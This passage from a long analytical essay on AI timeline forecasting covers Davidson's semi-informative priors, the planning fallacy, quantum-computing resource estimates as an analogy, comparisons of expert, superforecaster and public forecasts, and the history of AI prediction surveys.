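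| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

When a problem might be impossible, believing that it is easier can push a rational forecast later. By 2020, someone who expected AGI to be very hard still puts the chance that it is impossible near 20%, while someone who gave it a 1 in 10 chance of arriving in the first year now thinks it is probably impossible. The second person also gives AGI a lower chance of arriving by 2036 than someone who started at 1 in 100.

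Davidson finds the shift to 67% implausibly large and takes it as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20. This is reasonable if one is already confident that AGI is possible, but a sceptic could accept the shift instead. In his own estimate, Davidson gives impossibility a starting weight of about 10%. He chose this figure by intuition and raised it to cover the chance that AGI is possible but would almost certainly take more than a century of work, so the 10% combines infeasibility with extreme difficulty.

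### How much can the years of failure show?

Davidson and his critics raise several objections to the method, the most serious being that it ignores what AI systems can do. A forecaster who has seen a machine prove new theorems knows far more than one who knows only how many years have passed. Davidson accepts this and offers his result as a starting point for people to adjust. In his example, someone who could tell that AGI was at least five years away would lower the chance of its arrival by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Part of that fall comes from losing five of the sixteen years in which AGI could arrive.

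A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objects that AI research had no clear-cut first trial, so it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson replies to this kind of worry that trials are only a convenient way to describe a spread of beliefs. A forecaster can choose the first-trial probability to match a judgement about a longer period, such as a 25% chance of success within a century, and it then matters little whether a trial lasts a month or a year. This answers the objection about defining trials, but the forecaster still has to justify the judgement about the century.

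Giving every trial the same chance of success is also unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of success starts much lower, but after about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the simpler model's. The two converge because he holds the chance of success in the first century fixed, and because the model includes no information about how many steps remain. Someone who knew that most of the steps were still ahead would estimate a lower chance.

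Another objection would shorten the forecast timeline. A comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* argues that more people become interested in the question as AGI approaches, so a randomly chosen one of them probably lives close to its arrival. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling before AGI arrives. This argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, and forecasters in every earlier period could have used it to conclude that AGI was just as close, measured in doublings. It would also apply to any project that attracts growing interest, even if the project is impossible.

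The choice of comparisons matters more than any of these. History books record technologies that succeeded, so a list of major advances leaves out the projects that failed. Davidson tried to adjust for this, but had no good data on how many had failed. His firmest conclusion is therefore only that the failure to build AGI so far is not enough to push the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. Anyone who gives a lower chance must have expected, before the research began, that AGI would take centuries.

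### Why nobody can plan to be disappointed

Learning can lengthen a timeline, but a rational forecaster cannot expect it to do so on average. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains the principle, which follows from the rules of probability. For any hypothesis H and any evidence E that might turn up,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The left-hand side is the forecaster's probability now. The right-hand side is the average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is.

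Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2045 and is about to spend a month studying the subject. If the forecaster is certain that the study will lower this estimate to 30%, the estimate should already be 30%. The study can still be more likely to lower the estimate than to raise it. For example, an 80% chance of falling to 35% and a 20% chance of rising to 60% average out to the present 40%.

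The same applies to confidence in feasibility. Rational people could never expect study to make them both more confident that general AI is feasible and inclined to forecast a later arrival, so the claim under test cannot be a rule about them. If most people who study AI do change their minds in that way, then beginners typically start with too little confidence in feasibility and too much probability on early dates. The principle still allows any one person to change in that way, as the parcel customer and the seventy-year example show.

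An unbiased forecaster can expect their median to rise, however, because the principle covers probabilities and averages but not medians. Suppose someone believes that general AI is 10 years away with 60% probability and 100 years away with 40% probability, and is about to find out which. Their median is 10 years. It will either stay there or jump to 100, so on average it will rise. Their mean is 46 years before the discovery and, on average, still 46 years after it.

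Forecasts also lengthen when time passes and general AI does not arrive. In the seventy-year example, after ten years without success the conditional median wait grows from 36 years to 52, and the forecaster could have been 82% sure at the start that this would happen. The 18% chance of arrival during those ten years balances the likely lengthening, so the forecast is not biased, although people looking back at old forecasts in a world without general AI see only the lengthening.

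A shared surprise could also move thousands of people in the same direction. Forecasts would show bias only if the probabilities people give to fixed dates fell repeatedly, in response to different news, and by more than the continued absence of general AI explains. We need survey data to check whether real forecasters behave this way.

### Is the planning fallacy to blame?

If early forecasts are too short, one cause may be the planning fallacy, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. In a study that Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published in 1994, students predicted they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but they took 56. When asked how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible, they predicted 49.

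Buehler and his colleagues found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. The planning fallacy could therefore explain why AI researchers and company heads, who are forecasting their own work, give dates that are too early. It gives no reason to expect the first guesses of most people who read about AI to be too early, because they are predicting someone else's project.

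It also doesn't predict that experience will correct the error. The students tended to think about their plans for the current task and ignore how long similar tasks had taken them. A researcher with the same habit would keep missing dates and setting new ones that were also too early. The usual remedy is to look at the record of comparable projects, as Davidson does, rather than to learn more details of the plan.

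The planning fallacy also does not cover the other half of the claim. Students who underestimate how long a thesis will take still know that it can be done, so their mistake does not explain why anyone would start out doubting that general AI is feasible.

For outsiders, a likelier cause is that AI's abilities are easier to see than its limits. Anyone can watch a system write a program in a few seconds, but Patel came to expect general AI later only after long practical use. If this is the cause, practical experience should lengthen timelines more than general reading does. Learning more could also shorten the timelines of people who first met AI through its failures.

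### Quantum computing

Researchers in quantum computing learned that a useful machine was more feasible than it had seemed, but also that it would take more resources to build. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could quickly find the prime factors of large numbers, which would break the widely used encryption system RSA. But such a computer stores its information in qubits, which are so easily disturbed that errors would ruin any long calculation. It was reasonable to doubt that anyone could ever build a useful one.

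In 1996 Shor proposed a way to correct a quantum computer's errors, but it worked only if the error rate shrank as the calculation grew. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate* describes this condition as physically unreasonable. According to *Resource optimization for fault-tolerant quantum computing* (2014), three groups independently removed it soon afterwards. Their threshold theorems show that a quantum computer can reliably run a calculation of any length if the error rate of each operation is below some constant.

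The theorem did not persuade Dyakonov, who in *Is Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation Really Possible?* called its mathematics "somewhat detached from the physical reality". He argued that the proofs always include some idealised element, which leaves a gap between what is possible in principle and what is possible in practice. The first thresholds were also extremely demanding. In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*, Aharonov estimated hers at about one error in a million operations and hoped that others would find better methods. Others later did, and in 2024 Google's researchers showed experimentally that spreading a stored qubit over more hardware made it more reliable, as the theory predicts.

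Error correction requires many physical qubits for each reliable "logical" one. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that breaking RSA with numbers of 2,048 binary digits, a common size, would take about 6,200 logical qubits but 20 million physical ones, or roughly 3,200 for each logical qubit. Someone who knew only Shor's algorithm might have thought a few thousand qubits would be enough. Learning about error correction gave that person good reason to be more confident that the machine could be built and to expect it later. These hardware estimates do not show how many people actually changed their forecasts in this way.

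With their estimate of 20 million qubits, Gidney and Ekerå reduced the number of qubits multiplied by the running time to about a hundredth of comparable earlier estimates. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, then lowered the estimated number of qubits to below one million, with the same assumptions about the hardware.

Part of this reduction came from overturning a belief about difficulty. Researchers had widely assumed that factoring a number of n binary digits needed at least n logical qubits, because the calculation has to handle numbers of that length. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a method that uses approximate results and needs only a little more than half as many. Their method took about a thousand times as many basic operations as the 2019 one, and Gidney cut that number more than a hundredfold. He also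 found ways to use fewer resources to store idle qubits and to prepare the special states that the calculation uses up.

The gain is smaller than it looks from the number of qubits alone, because the calculation now takes up to a week instead of eight hours. A million qubits running for a week use about as many qubit-hours as 20 million running for eight hours. For a forecaster, however, the number of qubits probably matters more, because a machine that takes a week can still break the code.

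In 2026 the estimates fell further, but researchers also changed the assumed hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) also puts the requirement at 100,000 qubits by using codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. These codes need connections between distant qubits. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Overhead* (2013) had already shown that codes of this general kind could keep the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from growing with the size of the calculation. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) accepts that 100,000 or fewer may be enough, but proposes a larger machine and cautions that such codes would probably slow the calculation considerably.

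*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) has the lowest figure so far, estimating that 22,593 "cat qubits" could do the job in 3.14 days. Cat qubits are designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error, so the machine has less to correct. The estimate rises to about 45,000 in a less favourable case. Nobody has yet built the necessary hardware at this scale, so the drop from 20 million partly reflects greater optimism about engineering. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) assumed only scaled-up versions of existing hardware and still found an almost 20-fold reduction, to under half a million qubits, for another common kind of encryption.

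A forecaster who pushed quantum computing far into the future because of the estimate of 20 million qubits would now have to bring it forward, despite never having had a reason to doubt that it was feasible. The forecaster could have foreseen some of this. A resource estimate is what the best known method would need, so a better method on the same hardware can only lower it. Anyone who treated 20 million as a best guess rather than an upper limit was therefore likely to expect the machine too late.

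## Do people who know more about AI give later dates?

If learning about AI usually makes people expect general AI later, people who know a lot about AI should give later dates than people who know little. Several researchers have asked both groups the same question at about the same time. Their results conflict, partly because experts differ from other people in ways other than knowledge.

### Experts who gave later dates than the public

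In early 2017, Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, a computer that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were:

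| Chance of HLMI | Readers | AI experts | Robotics experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2026 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 50% | 2039 | 2061 | 2065 |
| 90% | 2060 | 2109 | 2118 |

The experts gave a date for an even chance of HLMI that was more than two decades later than the readers' date. They also thought fewer jobs were at risk of automation within two decades. Out of 70 occupations, the readers considered 36.5 at risk on average, compared with 31.1 for the AI experts and 29.0 for the robotics experts.

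Walsh's survey supports the idea that experts give later dates, but not that they are surer HLMI is feasible. Respondents could answer "after 2100" or "never", and Walsh does not report how many chose either. His medians of 2109 and 2118 are later than the last year offered as an answer, so they depend on how he converted "after 2100" and "never" into dates. They still imply that at least about half of the experts would not commit to a 90% chance of HLMI by 2100, whether because they thought it was hard or doubted it was possible.

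Some eminent researchers doubted that machines would ever far surpass people. Walsh recounts a 2016 poll in which Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the AAAI when we would achieve superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, a quarter said "never" and two-thirds said it would take more than 25 years. Someone could answer "never" and still think general AI feasible, because superintelligence is a much more demanding standard.

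The readers in Walsh's survey were not typical of the public. They found the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players, and 85% had a degree. People who read such an article and then volunteer for a survey about automation are probably more impressed by AI than most. The readers' 50% date of 2039 was almost the same as the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom got from a sample in which more than two-fifths had attended AGI conferences. So the people working most directly on general AI may have agreed more with these readers than with other AI researchers.

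### Differences within the field

The survey in *Forecasting Transformative AI* found the same division among people who attended AI conferences in 2018. Of the 164 respondents, 119 came from two large general conferences and 45 from a conference on human-level AI. One question asked when a single system would be able to do 99% of the tasks that people do for pay, at least as well as a typical person. After allowing for job, region and gender, respondents from the human-level AI conference expected to wait roughly half as long as the others. They were also more certain, with about half as many years between their 10% and 90% dates. (Both figures assume that the published results use natural logarithms.)

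Students, academics, engineers and executives did not clearly differ in their answers to this question. Conference, job, region and gender together explained at most about 16% of the variation in respondents' median dates for any of the survey's five scenarios, so people with similar backgrounds still disagreed widely.

AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, compared public predictions made since 2000. For each one, it estimated the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians:

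| Group | Predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

Here the outsiders gave the latest dates, the opposite of Walsh's result. But there were only six of them, and they had chosen to publish a prediction, so they represent the public even less well than Walsh's readers do. People also made these predictions over a period of at least 12 years, so some of the differences could come from timing.

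In an earlier analysis of the same collection, *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. According to Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, they had misread a column in a spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to record whether the person was an expert. As a result, I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, half of the outsiders' dates were more than 75 years away, compared with 8% of the AGI researchers'.

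### Do optimists choose the field?

People who expect AI to succeed soon have more reason to make a career of it, and those who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it directly. AI Impacts argues that this selection makes experts' dates earlier than those of randomly chosen people who became equally well informed. It estimates that selection makes AGI researchers' dates at most about two decades earlier than other AI researchers', and AI researchers' dates at most several more decades earlier than everyone else's. These are upper limits because they attribute the whole gap to selection, and AI Impacts accepts that greater expertise could explain some of it.

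Selection can even hide the effect of learning. Imagine 1,000 students, half of whom think general AI is 20 years away and half of whom think it is 60 years away. Suppose that 50 of the optimists and 10 of the pessimists become AI researchers, and that what they learn makes each of them add ten years. The median researcher now expects general AI in 30 years, while the median student outside the field expects it in 60. Comparing the two groups would suggest that expertise makes people expect general AI sooner, although what the researchers learned made all of them expect it later.

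The experts in Walsh's survey gave later dates than the readers, even though people who expect general AI soon should be more likely to enter the field. Learning about AI may have made the experts' dates later by more than the gap between the two groups. Or the readers may have been more strongly selected for expecting AI soon, in which case the survey is weak evidence about the effect of learning.

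AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* argues that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published, which would make a collection of public statements lean towards early dates even if researchers as a whole did not. Surveys avoid this by asking people who would not otherwise have published a date, but those with strong views may be more willing to reply. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 64% of the people invited from one AGI conference responded, compared with 31% overall.

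### Superforecasters and AI experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with people whose skill was in forecasting itself. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for four months. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given date that AGI exists, so the answers depend partly on what forecasters thought he would count. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the median answers:

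| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

The AI experts were more confident than the superforecasters that AGI would arrive this century, and they tended to expect it earlier. Timing accounted for most of the difference between the groups' 2050 forecasts. Dividing each group's 2050 figure by its 2100 figure gives the chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives by 2100, which was about 27% for the superforecasters and 53% for the AI experts. If the superforecasters had kept their 74.8% for 2100 but adopted the experts' view of timing, their 2050 figure would have risen from 20.5% to about 40%, most of the way to the experts' 46%.

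There were only five AI experts, so each median is a single person's answer, and one or two different participants could have changed it a great deal. The wider group of experts, which included specialists in nuclear weapons and biological risks, gave answers for 2050 and 2100 close to those of the AI experts. This makes the small sample slightly less worrying, but it also suggests that knowledge of AI may not be what set the experts apart.

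A follow-up survey found a smaller gap. Between November 2022 and February 2023, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts estimated the chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound economic change. The median estimate was 13% among superforecasters and 20% among AI experts. Both groups were far more doubtful than their answers about Bostrom would suggest. They had no financial incentive to be accurate this time.

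Some participants in the tournament thought that knowing more about AI led people to give earlier dates. One team suggested deferring somewhat to forecasters such as Cotra and Kurzweil, who had "put a lot of thought and research into the question". But people who already expect AGI soon have the most reason to study when it will come, so their early dates may have prompted their research rather than resulted from it.

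By 2026, superforecasters no longer gave later dates than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. On LEAP's AGI question, the superforecasters' conditional median was also slightly earlier than the experts', and the two groups were equally confident that AGI would arrive this century.

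The public in LEAP gave a later date than the experts, whereas Walsh's readers gave earlier ones. The two surveys asked very different questions, and Walsh's readers, unlike LEAP's public, had volunteered just after reading about an AI victory. The gaps in the public's knowledge may also have changed. An outsider in 2017 who had heard about the poker program might have known little about the obstacles to general AI, while an outsider in 2026 might know the obstacles but not how quickly AI was improving at software tasks.

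All three of LEAP's groups may have underestimated the pace of progress. While the survey was under way, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 80% success on tasks lasting 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the task length at that success rate doubled every 170 days, it would pass eight hours around the end of 2026.

### Whose forecasts have been most accurate?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders generally overestimated it slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

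Todd is one of the forecasters he assesses. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He acknowledges making some large errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

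The 2022 tournament gives a more systematic comparison. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. For a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

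Across all 38 questions with known answers, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts did worse on some questions about climate technology because they expected too much progress. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger.

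This suggests that specialists may expect fast progress in their own field whether or not it is coming. If so, they look well informed only when the field happens to move quickly. AI has moved unusually fast over the period that Todd assesses, so his ranking would favour whichever group tends to expect rapid progress, even if that group had no special knowledge.

Todd also scores forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, not of AGI's arrival. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks high scores leave most of the problem unsolved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Half of them expected HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030. Those who expected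 it later predicted the developments of 2025 slightly more accurately than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These forecasters also did not consistently underestimate progress. On FrontierMath they predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%, while on a test of fixing software problems they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%. They were much further off on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion instead of the $16 billion they expected.

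### What counts as knowing more?

Different kinds of forecasters may know different things. AI researchers understand how the systems work and what they lack, heads of AI companies may have seen models that nobody outside the company has used, and superforecasters have practice at estimating probabilities from incomplete evidence.

A researcher can know exactly what general AI still lacks without knowing how long it will take to supply. A doctor can say when a broken wrist will heal because thousands of others have healed before. The same doctor might be able to explain precisely why current drugs fail against a new disease and still have no idea when someone will find a cure. Predicting general AI is more like predicting the cure, since nobody has finished such a project before. Armstrong and Sotala argued that we should not expect experts to be good at predicting when AI will arrive, and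 the error in their spreadsheet does not affect that argument.

In 2017 Walsh named three areas in which AI still faced fundamental challenges: handling objects, common-sense reasoning and understanding language. He was right about all three at the time, but nobody could have predicted from the list alone which would see progress first. Within about six years, language models had made great progress on the last two, while robots still struggled with many objects that a child can handle.

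Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. The researchers' median was probably about 28 years too late, even though they knew far more about AI than most people do. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

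*Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy professionals. If technical knowledge strongly affected forecasts, the computer scientists should have differed from the economists. However, everyone on the panel had been invited because of some connection with AI, so the economists may have known much more about it than economists in general. Where experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

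Seeing unreleased models helps most with predicting the near future. If a company has already tested a model that it will release in six months, its leaders can predict the next six months partly by describing what they have seen. This could explain why their short-term predictions have been fairly accurate. Seeing unreleased models helps them much less in predicting 2040, because nobody has yet built the systems that will exist then.

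No one has shown that superforecasters' accuracy on near-term questions extends to technology decades ahead. Their answers about AGI were also not entirely consistent. In the tournament's follow-up survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years, a period ending only two years later. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

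The gap of nearly 70 years between the HLMI and full-automation dates in Grace and colleagues' survey suggests that AI researchers can be even more inconsistent. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* takes some of that survey's results as a sign that most AI researchers have no clear and consistent predictions. If so, a difference of ten or twenty years between two groups may be due as much to how a question was worded as to what the groups know.

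### Incentives

Money and reputation can also influence a forecast. The head of an AI company who says that AGI is close may find it easier to raise money, hire researchers and attract customers. Todd's results suggest that company leaders have not exaggerated much about the near future, where anyone can soon check their claims. They have less to lose by exaggerating about dates ten years away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also judges that company leaders have been too optimistic but among the most accurate about recent progress, and guesses that AGI will come later than they expect, perhaps by only a few years. Its judgment is probably not independent of Todd's, since he wrote an earlier 80,000 Hours review of the same subject.

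Not all incentives favour early dates. Walsh warned that disappointed public expectations had led to AI winters in the past, and he thought that the public's current expectations might need dampening. An academic who shares this worry might prefer to give a late date. This does not show that Walsh's respondents gave later dates than they believed, and they had little reason to do so in an anonymous survey.

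Forecasting tournaments try to reward accuracy instead. For distant questions, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. This encourages careful thought if everyone expects the others to think carefully, but it can also encourage agreement for its own sake. During the tournament, the spread of answers about Bostrom and AGI shrank by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among AI experts. There were only five such experts, so one person changing their mind could account for much of the increase.

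To separate the effect of knowledge from those of selection and incentives, researchers would have to follow the same people as they learn, or choose at random who gets to learn. The tournament came closest, because its participants spent months reading and answering one another's arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the experts nor the superforecasters substantially changed the other group's views on threats to humanity, even though both had an incentive to share their best arguments. This result concerns risks more than dates, and four months of debate is different from years of building AI systems. But it suggests that unfamiliarity with each other's arguments was not the only reason the two groups disagreed.

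## Have forecasts lengthened as AI research has advanced?

Researchers know far more about AI than they did in the 1950s, so their past forecasts are another test of the claim that learning more about AI makes people surer that general AI is feasible but inclined to expect it later. If the claim is right, doubts about feasibility should have faded over the decades and the expected arrival date moved later.

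The predicted arrival date of general AI can move later even if forecasters have not become more pessimistic. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years away, whenever people make them. Someone who predicted "25 years" in both 1970 and 1990 moved the date from 1995 to 2015 but expected the same wait. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard rate would also move the date later as time passed, even if nothing else changed. A longer predicted wait is therefore better evidence than a later date for the claim that researchers have found the problem harder than they thought.

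### The founders

In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field of AI, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two co-authors conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, another pioneer, told an audience that machines could already think, learn and create. He said that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), points out that he gave no date for this. He did predict that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry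 Kasparov, in 1997, so Simon was right that a machine could do it, but it took forty years instead of ten.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1982 he called it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that the early optimism may have arisen partly because some researchers thought it would be fairly easy to learn how the mind works. According to Newquist's 1994 history of the field, most of them expected to find out within years.

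Hans Moravec gave another reason in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could already do well on intelligence tests and at draughts, but they could not see or move as well as a one-year-old child. Moravec argued that this was because perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning was recent. Researchers had judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it felt to them, so they had assumed that seeing and walking were simple.

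Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. McCarthy was less willing to give a date. In a short 2005 manifesto, he wrote that people would achieve human-level AI but almost certainly needed new ideas first. He thought it might take five years or five hundred, though he was inclined to bet on the 21st century.

Minsky and McCarthy fit only the part of the claim about dates. Both came to think that general AI was harder than they had expected, but neither had doubted that it was feasible, so learning more could hardly have made them surer of that.

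### Early polls

The founders may also have been unusually optimistic for their time. In 1972 sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, all working in or near machine intelligence, answered a poll on how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. The AI researcher Donald Michie published the results a year later:

| Years until human-level computing | Answers | Share |
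|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |

Müller and Bostrom print the middle column as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says that Michie explained little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

Only one of the 62 scientists chose ten years, and the median answer was 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* observes that they expected a longer wait than most later survey respondents did, although they had seen fewer decades of failure. When the article was written, almost three quarters of their predictions could still have come true. The 50-year predictions were for 2022, so unless general AI had arrived by then, about 60% of the scientists predicted it too early.

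Comparing the founders' famous predictions with later surveys overstates how much opinion changed, because the founders are famous partly for making bold predictions. Two years before the poll, I. J. Good projected a date of 1993, which would have been earlier than most of the poll's answers.

Comparing polls with polls still suggests that researchers had become more pessimistic by 2006. That year's poll was taken at a Dartmouth conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting, attended by all the living participants of that meeting, other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. Of the 123 respondents, 50 said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 expected this to take more than 50 years. The 1972 poll seems to have had no "never" option, so sceptics would probably have chosen "more than 50 years". If so, the share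 who expected to wait more than 50 years, or for ever, rose from 40% in 1972 to 81% in 2006.

The founding conjecture had become less popular among people who knew much more about the subject. This counts against the claim, because later dates went with doubts about feasibility. But some of the doubt probably came from the demanding wording, since only 14% said "never" when the organisers asked about understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

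Within a few years the expected wait was much shorter. At a 2009 conference on general AI, 21 participants gave median dates of 2040 for passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. In 2011, 35 attendees of another conference gave a median of 2050 for human-level AI. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2040 for HLMI as the survey defined it. Had they expected a 50-year wait, as in 1972, they would have given a date of about 2062.

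But these surveys asked different kinds of people. Coefficient Giving warns that in most of the surveys it reviewed, participants were either mostly not AI scientists or mostly people who worked on human-level AI or were enthusiastic about it. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 29 answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, and their median forecast was 2050, ten years later than the whole sample's.

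### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 AI Impacts has avoided some of these problems by repeating nearly the same questions among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. These are the dates by which the combined forecasts reach 50% for HLMI, in the strict sense of machines that beat people at every task, and for full automation of labor, which covers every occupation:

| Asked in | Respondents | HLMI | Wait for HLMI | Full automation of labor |
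|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

(A wait of 37 years from 2022 gives 2059, so the exact figure is presumably between 2059 and 2060.)

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) never moved later. It hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shortened by roughly the six years that had passed. But the expected wait for full automation of labor grew from 120 years in 2016 to about 142 in 2022.

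Answers to the narrower questions also suggest that some researchers had become less optimistic. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks from the 2016 survey and found that the newer respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. They also expected machines to take longer to replace surgeons, shop assistants and truck drivers, but not AI researchers. These later dates for most tasks are hard to reconcile with a slightly earlier date for general AI. But the surveys did not have all the same respondents, and most had probably never worked out how their answers fitted together.

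*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that included some of the people who had answered in 2016. This group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, which lengthened the expected wait from 46 years to 57, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Researchers contacted for the first time had much the same views as the 2016 respondents, and the overall 50% date was 2060. Forecasts for several near-term milestones moved earlier.

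Those returning respondents are the best evidence in this series for the claim. They had three more years of experience and had seen language models improve, but as a group they expected HLMI later. The survey did not measure whether they had become more confident that it would ever arrive.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full-automation date 48 years earlier. The average date for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys moved by only one year, with respondents expecting 21 of the tasks earlier than before and 11 later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it may have changed researchers' views of general AI more than their views of particular tasks.

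The most recent survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, found the same trend. According to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, compared with 21% in 2016. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts had 1,580 respondents. It says that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample. The results were published in September 2026 but miss most of the changes of opinion in 2025 and 2026.

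### How far the medians depend on the method

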